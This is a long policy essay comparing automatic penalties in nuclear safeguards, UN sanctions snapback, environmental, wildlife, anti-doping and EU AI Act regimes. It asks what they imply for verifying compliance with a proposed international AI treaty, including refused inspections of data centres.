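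The two sides were partly talking about different breaches. As Murphy points out, the finding that the Board referred concerned the old, unexplained uranium traces. The strikes did not prevent Iran from explaining those traces between 2019 and June 2025. The strikes are relevant to the newer dispute over the bombed plants and 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

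Iran has a better case in that newer dispute, though not a complete one. A collapsed tunnel or unexploded bombs would be a good reason to delay a visit. In such cases, the standard agreement requires the state and the IAEA to promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. Carlson wrote in 2022 that nobody had ever invoked this clause. Iran could also report what it knows about the uranium without letting anyone into a damaged building, but it has not done so. It might reasonably fear that an exact account would help someone plan the next strike.

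Paragraph 19 may apply even when a state is not at fault for a gap in verification. An IAEA account of the safeguards system explains that the Board can inform the Security Council when "technical or other circumstances" prevent verification. On that reading, the Board could refer a state to the Council after someone else had bombed its sites. A similar paragraph in an AI treaty would have the same weakness as a rule that holds the host state responsible for sabotaged seals.

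Russia and China, which can each veto Security Council sanctions, joined Iran in stating that the referral lacked a legal basis. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling the referral "an exercise in futility". Older Council sanctions had already returned in 2025. On 21 September Iran's foreign minister dealt indirectly with the American envoy in New York, and three days later President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Arms Control Association described the diplomacy as stalled.

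### Five other cases

The Board has handled other reporting failures very differently, as Findlay, Goldschmidt and Carlson describe.

| State | What it had not reported | Access | Board's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | Full, at the new government's invitation | Noncompliance, in a statement by the chair | Report to the Security Council for information; little publicity |
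| Libya, 2003–04 | Over a decade of work towards enrichment; weapon design documents | Full, beyond its legal duties | Noncompliance, March 2004 | Report for information only; Washington eased sanctions the next month |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium | Good, after early moves that could look like concealment | No finding, though "serious concern" | IAEA concluded for 2007 that all material was in peaceful use |
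| Egypt, 2005 | 67 kg of a uranium compound, fuel rods, and irradiation experiments up to 2003 | Good | No finding | By the 2008 report, enriched particles still unexplained |
| Syria, 2008–11 | A suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 | Samples from the bombed site; other sites and documents refused | Noncompliance, 2011 | Report to the Security Council |

Romania and Libya did not resist findings of noncompliance and were not harmed by them. Romania's new government found the plutonium while reorganising a research institute at the end of April 1992 and invited inspectors in May. The Board made its finding on 17 June, less than two months after the discovery. ElBaradei later wrote that the government wanted to discredit Nicolae Ceaușescu, the former dictator. Libya announced in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it was giving up its weapons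 programme, and the Board made its finding less than three months later.

South Korea also reported its own experiments, which it discovered in June 2004 while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. It said scientists had carried them out without the government's knowledge. The IAEA discovered Egypt's failures when it noticed published scientific papers describing undeclared work. Egypt blamed uncertainty about what it had to report. Goldschmidt considers that a weak excuse. He also rejects the idea that the papers made up for the missing reports, since a state could then publish an article somewhere and claim to have been open. Carlson attributes both countries' omissions to poor training, weak regulators and a poor safeguards culture.

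### What a strict rule would have done

Suppose the IAEA had replaced the Board's vote with one of two automatic rules. Under an *omission rule*, the agency would refer a state to the Security Council whenever inspectors confirmed that it had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. Under an *access rule*, the agency would refer a state that kept inspectors out for 30 days after a formal request.

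The omission rule would have changed nothing for Romania or Libya, which the Board referred anyway. It would also have sent South Korea to the Security Council in November 2004 and Egypt in February 2005. Iran would have gone there in June 2003, 27 months before the Board found it in noncompliance. But the rule might well have missed the states that hid their activities best. In North Korea, the evidence was a mismatch of dates in a laboratory analysis and a waste tank that nobody had visited. In Syria, inspectors had uranium particles of unknown origin from a site that the government had since cleared and levelled. In both cases, someone would have had to judge the evidence before the rule could apply.

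Three of the seven governments (Romania, Libya and South Korea) had reported their omissions to the IAEA themselves or admitted them publicly. A rule that treated them like the other four would have given the next government a reason to keep quiet. The same problem arose with Syria's chemical declaration.

The access rule would have sorted the cases better. It would never have applied to Romania, Libya or, as far as the accounts show, Egypt. South Korea is less certain, because Goldschmidt's *Safeguards Noncompliance* lists it among the countries where inspectors had met delays or refusals but doesn't say how long these lasted. In North Korea, a deadline counted from the Board's resolution of 25 February 1993 would have expired on 27 March, five days before the actual finding. A deadline counted from the refusals of September 1992 would have expired about five months earlier. Syria's case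 would have reached the Council around the end of 2008 if the Board had made its formal request that November, as Goldschmidt thought it should have, but the Board didn't send it there until 2011.

The access rule might have applied to Iran even before inspectors saw Natanz, because a visit Iran had agreed to for October 2002 did not take place until late February 2003. It would have applied again after the 2025 strikes, when Iran had an excuse the others lacked.

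The seven cases make the access rule look more accurate than it probably is. They all reached the Board because something about them was suspicious, so they are weak evidence about states that refuse access for innocent reasons or out of stubbornness. Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1997, although it later turned out to have had no stockpiles left by then.

Goldschmidt proposes a milder remedy at the Board. He would treat any special report by the director-general on a single state as a report of noncompliance unless the report said otherwise, and leave the Board free to decide what to do about it. He would have the Board report South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council for information, as it did Libya, with praise for their cooperation. That would separate a finding of noncompliance from punishment and remove ElBaradei's reason for avoiding the word. Governments may not believe in that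 separation, however. In 2004 South Korea mounted a diplomatic campaign to avoid being found noncompliant.

### Cooperation or alliances

The Board's defenders can point out that Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt cooperated and faced no sanctions as a result of their cases. North Korea and Iran refused inspectors, or gave way only in part, and the Security Council eventually imposed sanctions on both. Libya is the best evidence that cooperation made the difference. It was an old adversary of the United States with an admitted weapons programme, and it got milder treatment than Iran because it opened everything to inspectors.

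Cooperation explains the findings themselves less well, since all four of those states cooperated but the Board made findings against only two. The governments' own wishes fit the outcomes better. Romania's new rulers were exposing their predecessors and Libya had already confessed, whereas South Korea opposed a finding of noncompliance. The size of the breach does not explain the difference, since Romania's case involved only 100 milligrams of plutonium, while South Korea, which was spared, had experimented with both enrichment and plutonium separation.

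Critics see political motives in the Board's decisions not to find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance. South Korea was taking part in the talks over North Korea's nuclear weapons, where a finding would have embarrassed it. The Board had also not yet made a finding against Iran, whose breaches were much worse. Goldschmidt thinks that these considerations played a dominant part, and that the Board then spared Egypt partly because it had spared South Korea and did not want to group Egypt with Iran. His account carries weight because he was head of safeguards at the time, but he was also defending his department's work.

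Governments have used their votes to protect friends, and sometimes perhaps themselves. China opposed the finding against North Korea in 1993 and the referral of Iran in 2026. Libya voted against the North Korean finding while its own weapons programme was secret, and Syria voted against referring Iran in 2006, five years before the Board found Syria in noncompliance.

Even so, the record is not enough to separate the two explanations completely, because none of the cases that reached the Board involved a close American ally that shut inspectors out for months. There was also no case against the United States, China or Russia. The NPT recognises those three as nuclear-weapon states, so they do not have to sign the standard safeguards agreement, and the Board has never had to vote on whether one of them had broken it. An AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China first.

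## What makes a consequence automatic, and where such rules already exist

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Security Council, but the Council does not have to act on the report. It imposed sanctions on North Korea 13 and a half years after the Board's report. Drafters of an automatic consequence have to decide which of these steps should no longer require a vote.

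### Four degrees of automaticity

Suppose a state misses the 31 March deadline for its register of chip clusters. A treaty could deal with this in four ways.

- *Lapse.* A right ends on a fixed date and nobody decides anything. Each state's permit to import AI chips might last a year and renew only when the next register arrives.
- *Default.* The consequence follows unless a vote stops it. Other parties would have to stop selling the state chips on 30 April unless the council voted to let sales continue.
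- *Mandatory referral.* An official or committee must pass the case on, but whoever receives it chooses the response. The verifying body would have to report the missing register, and the council could then do nothing.
- *Discretion.* Every step is optional. The council could discuss the missing register if a member raised it.

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member automatically loses its vote in the General Assembly when its debt to the UN reaches two full years' contributions. A clerk can tell from the accounts whether this has happened. Iran lost its vote under this rule in January 2022 and regained it within weeks, after South Korea paid about $18 million from Iranian funds frozen in its banks. The IAEA has a similar rule, which is why one Board member could not vote on Iran in June 2026.

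Even a rule this plain can fail against a powerful state. By 1964 the Soviet Union was two years behind on its UN dues because it refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it considered unlawful. The United States insisted on applying Article 19, which would have taken away the Soviet vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly got through its session almost without voting so that nobody would have to apply the rule, and the United States dropped its demand in August 1965.

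Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against them. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute makes referral mandatory once the Board has found noncompliance. The 1997 travel ban on Iraqi officials was discretionary because the Security Council voted at every stage.

When a council has discretion over a consequence and needs a majority to impose it, a deadlock spares the accused state. If the consequence is the default, it takes effect despite a deadlock, because the council needs a majority to stop it.

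### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, wanted to remove the Security Council's option of doing nothing about noncompliance. In a 2008 study, *IAEA Safeguards: Dealing Preventively with Non-Compliance*, he drafted a resolution that the Council would adopt once, without naming any country, and that would then apply to any state the IAEA reported for noncompliance.

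1. If the IAEA asks, the Council requires the state to grant wider inspection rights.
2. The IAEA's director-general reports within 60 days, and then every quarter, on whether the state is cooperating fully.
3. If the director-general cannot report full cooperation, the Council orders the state to suspend uranium conversion, enrichment and reprocessing, including research. A further report is due within 60 days.
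4. If the state still refuses, the Council orders all other states to suspend military supplies to it and military cooperation with it.

After that the Council would decide case by case, as it does now. A state that defied every order could lose its arms suppliers about four months after the first resolution. Iran faced its first sanctions 37 months after ElBaradei's report of November 2003.

The wider inspection rights in Goldschmidt's draft address problems inspectors had in Iran. At the Kalaye Electric workshop in 2003, Iranian officials said they had no keys to one building. Inspectors got full access in May but could not take samples until August, by which time Iran had altered the premises considerably. The draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours to places, people and original documents. They could record interviews on their own equipment, use their own transport and open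 a permanent office in the country. These rights would end once the IAEA concluded that the state's declarations were correct and complete.

A refused inspection could start the sequence of consequences. Goldschmidt argues that denying access is intentional by definition, and that inspectors should report any denial that lasts more than a few days without a legitimate safety reason. Where the IAEA has a legal right to enter, he would treat the denial as noncompliance, though the Board would still have to agree.

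He also thinks governments would find it easier to agree on penalties in advance, when they don't know which state will face them. A second standing resolution would cover a state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after a finding of noncompliance. The IAEA would seal the nuclear equipment the state had obtained under safeguards and remove it as soon as possible. Without such a rule, a state can escape an automatic penalty by leaving the treaty that contains it.

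Goldschmidt's plan is only partly automatic. Under his draft, the Council "shall forthwith adopt" a specific resolution at each step, so the members would still vote three times, and any permanent member could break its promise and use its veto. In effect, he proposes a mandatory referral with a pledge about how to vote. For the plan to work as a default, the suspension of enrichment would have to take effect as soon as the director-general's report arrived.

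### Ramberg's nine weeks

Bennett Ramberg, who had worked at the State Department under the first President Bush, proposed a much harsher timetable in *How to Halt the Spread of Nukes* (2009). It would start once the IAEA had found a state in material breach and the state had failed to repair the breach within a set time.

| Week | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Security Council gives the state two weeks to reverse course verifiably |
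| 3 | All international commerce with the state stops |
| 5 | Commercial flights stop |
| 7 | A naval and air blockade begins |
| 9 | Military action |

Ramberg wanted governments to know that cheating would have certain and serious consequences. This would deter them only if they believed that other states would go to war on schedule, over a finding that might rest on incomplete evidence. If the schedule had started when the Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005, military action would have been due from 19 November, over breaches that ElBaradei had not linked to a weapons programme.

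The week-three measure would also affect the whole population, whereas Goldschmidt chose a ban on military cooperation partly because it would not affect ordinary citizens.

### Ford's three objections

Christopher Ford replied to both plans in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009). He had represented the United States at IAEA Board meetings on Iran from 2003, and he shared the planners' frustration with Russian and Chinese vetoes. As a lawyer, he at first doubted whether the Council could bind itself over a case that did not yet exist, but he found no persuasive reason why it couldn't, and his objections were mostly political.

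Under both plans, a finding by the IAEA Board in Vienna would trigger the penalty automatically. The Board would in effect decide who faced sanctions, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have to agree among themselves to stop a penalty rather than to impose one. Ford, who took part in the Board's arguments over Iran, thought this extra power would make it more partisan. He is scathing about ElBaradei, so he is not a neutral witness, but ElBaradei's avoidance of the word "noncompliance" supports him. The word would have been even harder to use if it had led straight to sanctions.

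Ford also doubted that the permanent members would agree. He saw no reason for Russia or China to give up the vetoes they used to protect Iran.

The third objection concerns Ramberg's cure period. When someone exposed a secret site, Iran had usually let inspectors in eventually, sometimes after cleaning or levelling it. Ford argued that if this counted as a cure, a state could keep the benefits of whatever it managed to hide and face no penalty for what was found. He compared this to letting a caught burglar buy the stolen goods.

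How far this holds depends on the breach. Filing an accurate register three weeks late repairs all the damage, but opening a data centre to inspectors three weeks late cannot undo a training run that finished in the meantime.

Ford concluded that only a modest version of Goldschmidt's plan had a chance. He supported the parts that would strengthen inspectors and expected little from anything that looked like punishment.

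### UN sanctions return to Iran

Sixteen years later, the Security Council used a default rule in Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal. The resolution lifted the Council's earlier sanctions but included a way to bring them back, which diplomats called "snapback". Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution *continuing* the relief within 30 days.

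This reversed the usual effect of the veto. Sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution keeping them off, and the United States, Britain or France could block that resolution. Russia therefore could not protect Iran with its own veto. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls the device a "trigger termination". The earlier examples she found ended sanctions instead of restoring them. The Council's 1999 sanctions on the Taliban, for instance, were to end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden.

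Britain, France and Germany sent their notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by the same count. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists those votes by country. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

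The trigger was a letter, which made it as easy to certify as any in this field. The British ambassador pointed out that the process required only a notification from a participant that believed there was significant non-performance. Nobody had to prove the accusation to the Council. Deciding whether a breach has occurred usually delays a penalty, but the deal left that judgement to each participating government. The accusation was well supported, since IAEA reports had documented that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits and restricting the agency's monitors.

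Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions came back. They make three arguments:

- *The accusers had broken the deal themselves.* The United States left it in 2018, and Russia says that the Europeans' own violations cost them the right to use snapback. Resolution 2231 gives the right to any "participant State" and attaches no condition about good conduct.
- *The accusers skipped a step.* The deal told a complaining state to use its internal dispute procedure, which takes up to 35 days, before going to the Council. A document that the United Nations (2025) circulated makes this point. The three European governments had opened that procedure in January 2020, and the two sides disagree about whether this was enough.
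- *Resolution 2231 has expired.* It was due to end on 18 October 2025, with the old sanctions permanently gone. Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. The argument works only if one of the others does, because the expiry clause applied only if nobody had used snapback first.

The Europeans have the stronger legal argument, at least on the text. But five years earlier they helped show that an automatic rule depends on governments recognising it. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because they no longer regarded Washington as a participant. The Council never held the vote, and almost every government, including Britain, France and Germany, ignored the American announcement that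 the sanctions were back.

After September 2025 the European Union and Britain reimposed their measures, while Russia and China treated the UN sanctions as void. Each government enforces sanctions at its own ports and banks, so a default rule at the UN cannot stop a shipment that Russia allows. The two states also disabled the UN's own system for overseeing the sanctions. The committee responsible has no chair, and diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026) that the two states had rejected all eight experts whom UN staff proposed in April 2026 for the panel that would report violations. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel, which had never met.

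That veto shows that one part of a rule can be automatic while another is discretionary. Resolution 2231 protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but the panel's mandate needed a new vote every year. France has said it will look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

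This only partly refutes Ford's objections. He thought the permanent members would never accept such a rule, yet in 2015 all fifteen Council members voted for one. But they gave up much less than Ramberg wanted, because the rule covered a single country for ten years and could only restore penalties the Council had already approved. Washington would hardly have agreed to lift sanctions if a Russian veto could then permanently block their return, and Galbraith notes that members hesitate to pass resolutions they may be unable to undo.

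He was right that the power to decide would move, but it went to individual governments, not to the IAEA. The accusers also kept control over what counted as a cure. They offered Iran more time if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA that month, which Algeria welcomed, but the Europeans judged that Iran had not met their terms. Letting accusers decide what counts as a cure prevents a state from escaping the consequence with a minor concession, but it makes the outcome depend on their discretion again.

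The sanctions did not reopen Iran's nuclear sites either. According to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), Grossi told the Council on 27 October 2026 that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant and that Iran had not given the access he needed, even at sites the attacks had missed. A second war had broken out in February, so the record cannot show how Iran would have responded to the sanctions in peacetime.

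### Kyoto's trading rights

Some treaties outside the security field routinely penalise poor reporting. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012 and let them sell spare allowances to one another. To trade, a country had to keep a reliable national system for estimating its emissions and file an inventory every year. It failed the reporting requirement if the inventory was more than six weeks late or left out a source that accounted for 7 per cent or more of the country's emissions.

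Under the Kyoto Protocol, teams of outside experts reviewed countries' greenhouse gas inventories and passed unresolved problems to an enforcement branch of ten people. If the branch found that a country had failed to meet the requirements, it had to suspend the country's right to trade emissions units. Nobody else voted, and the electronic log that recorded transfers could reject a sale by a suspended country. The branch suspended Greece in 2008, Bulgaria in 2010, and Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania in 2011, all over the quality of their national systems for estimating emissions. Greece had let its capacity lapse while moving the work from one institution to another.

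All five countries repaired their systems and regained the right to trade within a year. They had reason to hurry, especially the four in eastern Europe, which had large surpluses of allowances to sell. The suspensions therefore improved reporting, at least in the reviewers' judgment, among governments that wanted to keep trading.

Kyoto's rules set a harsher penalty for exceeding the cap itself. A country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. Canada, which was far over its limit, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the Protocol, and never took the deduction.

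### Wildlife and tuna

Members of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, must report each year on the trade they have permitted. If the convention's Standing Committee finds that a member has failed to report for three years running without adequate justification, the convention recommends that other members stop trading with it in listed species. The committee has used this rule since the early 2000s, mostly against small, poor or war-torn states, including Somalia. Governments that export a lot of wildlife products tend to send the missing reports once the committee warns them, but a state without a working government may not be able to.

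The three-year wait is tolerable for reports on orchids and parrots, but in that time a data center with a thousand H100s could complete 47 training runs at the level MIRI's draft prohibits.

In 2011, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas adopted a rule that matches the penalty more closely to the breach. Members must report their catch of each species, even if it is zero. A member that sends no data on blue marlin, for example, can lose the right to keep blue marlin, starting the following year and lasting until the data arrive. The commission reviews each case first, so the ban is not fully automatic. It is hard to say how much the rule has improved the data, because the commission also writes to members about missing data and helps poorer members collect theirs.

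The duty to report zeros closes the gap left by the OPCW's voluntary "nil" returns. The tuna rule also limits the harm from a mistaken penalty. A nation barred from catching one species because a form was lost can resume once it sends the form, and it can still catch other species in the meantime.

### Three whereabouts failures

Elite athletes face a stricter rule. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, those in the main testing pools must say every quarter where they will be, with a one-hour slot each day when testers can find them. Any combination of three missed tests and faulty filings within 12 months is a doping offence, and nobody has to show that the athlete took anything. The usual ban is two years, which a tribunal can reduce to one if the athlete was less at fault.

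Counting three failures within 12 months is less mechanical than it looks. In 2019 American officials dropped a case against the sprinter Christian Coleman because the rules backdated one of his filing failures to the first day of the quarter, which put it outside the 12 months. He missed another test that December, and a tribunal banned him for two years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the ban to 18 months, but he still missed the Tokyo Olympics.

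In another case, a tribunal cleared the 400-metre runner Salwa Eid Naser in 2020, partly because a tester had gone to the wrong door. The court overturned that decision the next year and banned her for two years. Both disputes were about dates and locations, which a treaty's inspectors would also have to record.

The World Anti-Doping Code presumes that a whereabouts failure, such as a missed test, was negligent, so the athlete has to explain it. This makes deliberately dodging testers risky, though nobody knows how many athletes would try it without the rule. Unlike a state, which can leave a treaty, an athlete can't leave the testing system and keep competing.

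### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a rule of this sort for advanced AI. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, for breaching the Act's substantive duties. The Commission can also fine them for ignoring a request for information, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing to open a model for evaluation.

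The maximum fine in every case is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for withholding a document, as much as for the conduct the document might reveal. The equal maximum removes part of the incentive to withhold evidence in the hope of a smaller fine.

The only mechanical step under the EU AI Act is the request for information, which must state what the Commission wants and by when, so an official can certify that no answer came. The Commission must then show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and hear its defence. Even then, the Act leaves the fine to the Commission's discretion, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. The Commission gained these powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. A contested case opened that month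 would probably not have finished by December, so there is no record yet of whether the threat of a fine improves reporting.

| Rule | What sets it off | Who must still act | How the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN voting rights | Debt of two years' contributions | Nobody, though the Assembly can grant an exception | The member pays |
| Kyoto trading rights | Late or unreliable emissions reporting | An enforcement branch decides the facts, then must suspend | The branch accepts the repairs |
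| CITES trade suspension | No annual report for three years | The Standing Committee, then each trading partner | The reports arrive and the committee agrees |
| Tuna retention ban | No catch data for a species, even zero | The commission, after a review | The data arrive |
| Anti-doping ban | Three whereabouts failures in 12 months | A tribunal, if the athlete contests it | It runs out after one to two years |
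| EU AI Act fine | No answer, a misleading answer or no model access | The Commission, and the court on appeal | The company pays |

The rules that worked most smoothly took away something the organisation controlled, such as a vote in its assembly or an entry in its trading log. CITES, by contrast, has to rely on other governments to turn shipments away, as the Security Council does with Iran.

### Inspections set off by unusual computing

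A verifying body also controls an inspection until its inspectors reach the host's site. In 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a global network to monitor computing, which would combine data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services with data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site when the network found an anomaly, when a state asked, or as part of routine visits to the largest facilities.

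The design is based on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In that record, international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This shows that such bodies can run cameras and sensors continuously, but not that their alarms would be accurate enough to start inspections. Seals and cameras at a reactor detect simple physical changes, while a jump in a data centre's power use may come from a new customer.

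The proposal leaves the calibration of the triggers for later work, but false alarms could cause many needless inspections. If a treaty covered 1,000 data centres, and the network checked each one monthly and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, there would be about 120 needless inspections a year. A country with half the data centres would receive about 60 of them, three times the number of challenge inspections that MIRI's draft would oblige any party to accept.

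A needless inspection disrupts an honest operator and puts its secrets at some risk, but it does far less harm than a halt in chip supplies. The proposal is close to the modest version that Ford thought governments might accept, but it adds a duty to open the site and allows no penalty until somebody has looked inside. It goes a step further than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state has to request an inspection first.

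### Agreeing on consequences before anyone is accused

Penalties for refusing such an inspection would be harder to settle in advance. Goldschmidt expected agreement to be easier while nobody knew whom the rules would affect. In an AI treaty everyone would know, because the United States and China have most of the large data centres, and each would read every clause as a rule about itself and its rival. The five permanent members could accept Resolution 2231 more easily because the sanctions could only be reimposed on Iran.

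The United States and China have both accepted a trade rule under which rulings against them are adopted by default. Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has adopted its judges' rulings unless every member, including the winner, votes against them. Before then, a losing government could block a ruling on its own. Both countries have lost cases under the newer rule and changed some of their laws and tariffs as a result.

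The rule still needed judges to hear appeals, and members appointed those judges by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear a case, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. Russia and China also blocked the appointment of the experts on Iran. An AI treaty with a default penalty would need a rule for who certifies that the penalty has been triggered if one party refuses to approve the inspectors or the clerk.

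## Whether a procedural breach can stand in for a substantive one

A clerk can certify that a state kept inspectors out of a data centre for more than 24 hours. Other governments care about the refusal because of what may have happened inside. A treaty can deal with that suspicion in three ways.

- *Evidence.* The refusal makes a banned training run more likely, and whoever judges the case weighs it with everything else they know.
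- *Presumption.* The treaty obliges the council to treat the state as having carried out a banned run unless the state proves that it did not.
- *Offence.* The treaty penalises the refusal itself, and nobody has to decide whether there was a run.

A government might turn inspectors away from a hall with a thousand H100s because its intelligence service uses the machines. If the treaty treats the refusal only as evidence of a violation, electricity records showing that the hall stood nearly idle could outweigh it. If the treaty presumes a violation, the government would have to prove that the chips were not used illegally. If refusal is itself an offence, the government is penalised for refusing, whatever the chips were used for.

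A refused inspection is useful evidence of a violation only if violators refuse much more often than compliant states do. Presuming a violation from a refusal is fair only if an innocent state can also prove its innocence, which is hard when the charge concerns a past computation. To rule out a banned run at half speed in a hall that size, the state would have to account for about three-quarters of its chips' time over 90 days, with records that a rival would believe. It could do that at a declared site where the verifying body's own monitors kept the records. At an undeclared site it would have only the operator's logs, which an honest operator may have deleted months ago.

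An offence avoids both problems. It needs a clear duty and a penalty that fits the harm of the refusal.

### The presumption in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains one express presumption, in Article II, paragraph 2(a). AI development that violates the training limits and that the verifying body has not authorised "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Somebody must still prove that the illegal run took place, but not what it was for.

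Purpose matters because Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence that violate certain other articles. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, though parties should try sanctions and diplomacy first except in emergencies. A company that trained a drug-discovery model above the limit without approval would count as trying to build superintelligence, and the paragraph includes no way for its government to rebut that.

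A refused inspection does not activate the presumption. It would breach Article X, which is not among the articles whose violation can justify Protective Actions. Article V, which is among them, requires a register of chips. But a late or false register would justify action only with credible evidence of an attempt at superintelligence, and the presumption supplies that evidence only after a run over the limits.

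An unreported run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is less clear, because Article IV contains both the ban on large runs and the duty to report medium ones. The run probably falls outside the presumption. If a missing approval were enough to violate "the limits", the separate condition that nobody had authorised the work would be redundant. A hostile government could still treat a missing report as an attempt at superintelligence. The drafters could prevent this by naming the two prohibited levels, 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 10²³ for post-training.

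The draft mostly treats procedural breaches as offences with discretionary penalties. Once the Executive Council determines that a party has violated the agreement in any way, the Council can demand more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

Under the draft, doubt alone can also lead to restrictions, without anyone having to prove or presume cheating. Under Article VII, if the verifying body cannot get enough assurance that chips are not doing banned work, the owner must switch them off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. If a state withholds the data for a proposed training run, the body can refuse permission for it. Switching off a data centre costs its owner a great deal of money.

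### Whether a violator must also break a procedural duty

The case for treating a procedural breach as evidence of a substantive one depends on three premises. The first is that a state which breaks the limits will also break a procedural duty, and MIRI's draft is written so that this is almost always true. To carry out a banned run in a declared facility, someone would have to get past monitors and inspectors by tampering with the equipment or lying about the run. A run in a hidden facility would mean that the state's register is false. Splitting the work among many small clusters would not avoid these duties, because the draft counts chips networked for a joint workload as one covered cluster.

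A clerk may not notice that the state left its rented hall off the register, because the state still filed on time. It can also admit inspectors to its declared sites and leave every seal intact, and it has more reason than an honest state to keep the rest of its paperwork in order.

A violator's position gets worse when inspectors ask to see the right building, because it must then refuse, delay, or clean up and hope they find nothing. Goldschmidt thinks this makes refusals very informative. He quotes an unnamed official who concluded from twenty years of cases that "a 'smoke screen' usually is as telling and dangerous as a 'smoking gun.'" Goldschmidt himself writes that denying prompt access or refusing to let inspectors take samples has often indicated undeclared activities, and he names Iran, North Korea, South Korea and possibly Syria as examples.

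His list shows that states with something to hide often refuse inspections, but not how often a state that refuses has nothing to hide, because he does not count the refusals that concealed no violation. The list also leaves out Iraq, which kept inspectors out in 1997 when it had no stockpiles.

### Why compliant states refuse

The next premise, that states which keep the limits rarely break procedural duties, is false for deadlines, since 23 per cent of the states that declared chemical activity for 2024 filed late. It is probably true of refused inspections in peacetime, but an honest state might still keep inspectors out for several reasons.

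A government that has not broken the treaty's substantive limits may still refuse an inspection, most obviously to protect secrets such as a company's model weights or its own codebreaking. Some governments may even want to look guilty, as Duelfer thought Saddam Hussein did to deter Iran. A government that feared a stronger neighbour could likewise welcome rumours that it had a secret AI model.

A state may also miss a declaration or refuse an inspection because it is unable to comply. A ministry may have no legal power to open a private data centre, or may not know who owns the chips inside it.

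War damage can make it dangerous to inspect a site where nothing illegal happened, and it can destroy the logs that would clear the state. MIRI's draft would make such damage more likely, because it permits strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. After such a strike, the other parties could learn very little from the state's refusal to admit inspectors.

Drafters can make a refused inspection stronger evidence of a substantive breach by leaving states fewer innocent reasons to refuse. Managed access removes the best of those reasons, and a short list of permitted excuses with fixed time limits deals with some of the others.

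### Apples in a box

The last premise is that an innocent state would admit inspectors, so refusal implies guilt. Economists proved a similar result about sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose closed box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie.

If a seller says nothing about how many apples are in a box, the box must be empty, because with three apples he could truthfully have said "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers therefore assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so he gains nothing by being vague and may as well give the exact number. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (working paper 1979, journal version 1981)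 reaches the same conclusion about salesmen, that buyers should assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

The same argument applies to a treaty. A government with no hidden chips would say so and prove it. A government with a few would admit to them so that others didn't suspect it of having many, and so only the government with the most to hide would stay silent.

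Inferring a substantive breach from a procedural one works only under certain conditions, and a treaty meets few of them. In Grossman's model, the seller can communicate and prove the facts at negligible cost. His example of someone who can't is a doctor who could explain his contribution to ulcer research to a patient only by teaching him four years of medicine. A government that wants to prove its chips ran only permitted work has a similar difficulty, since the proof may involve showing foreigners the work.

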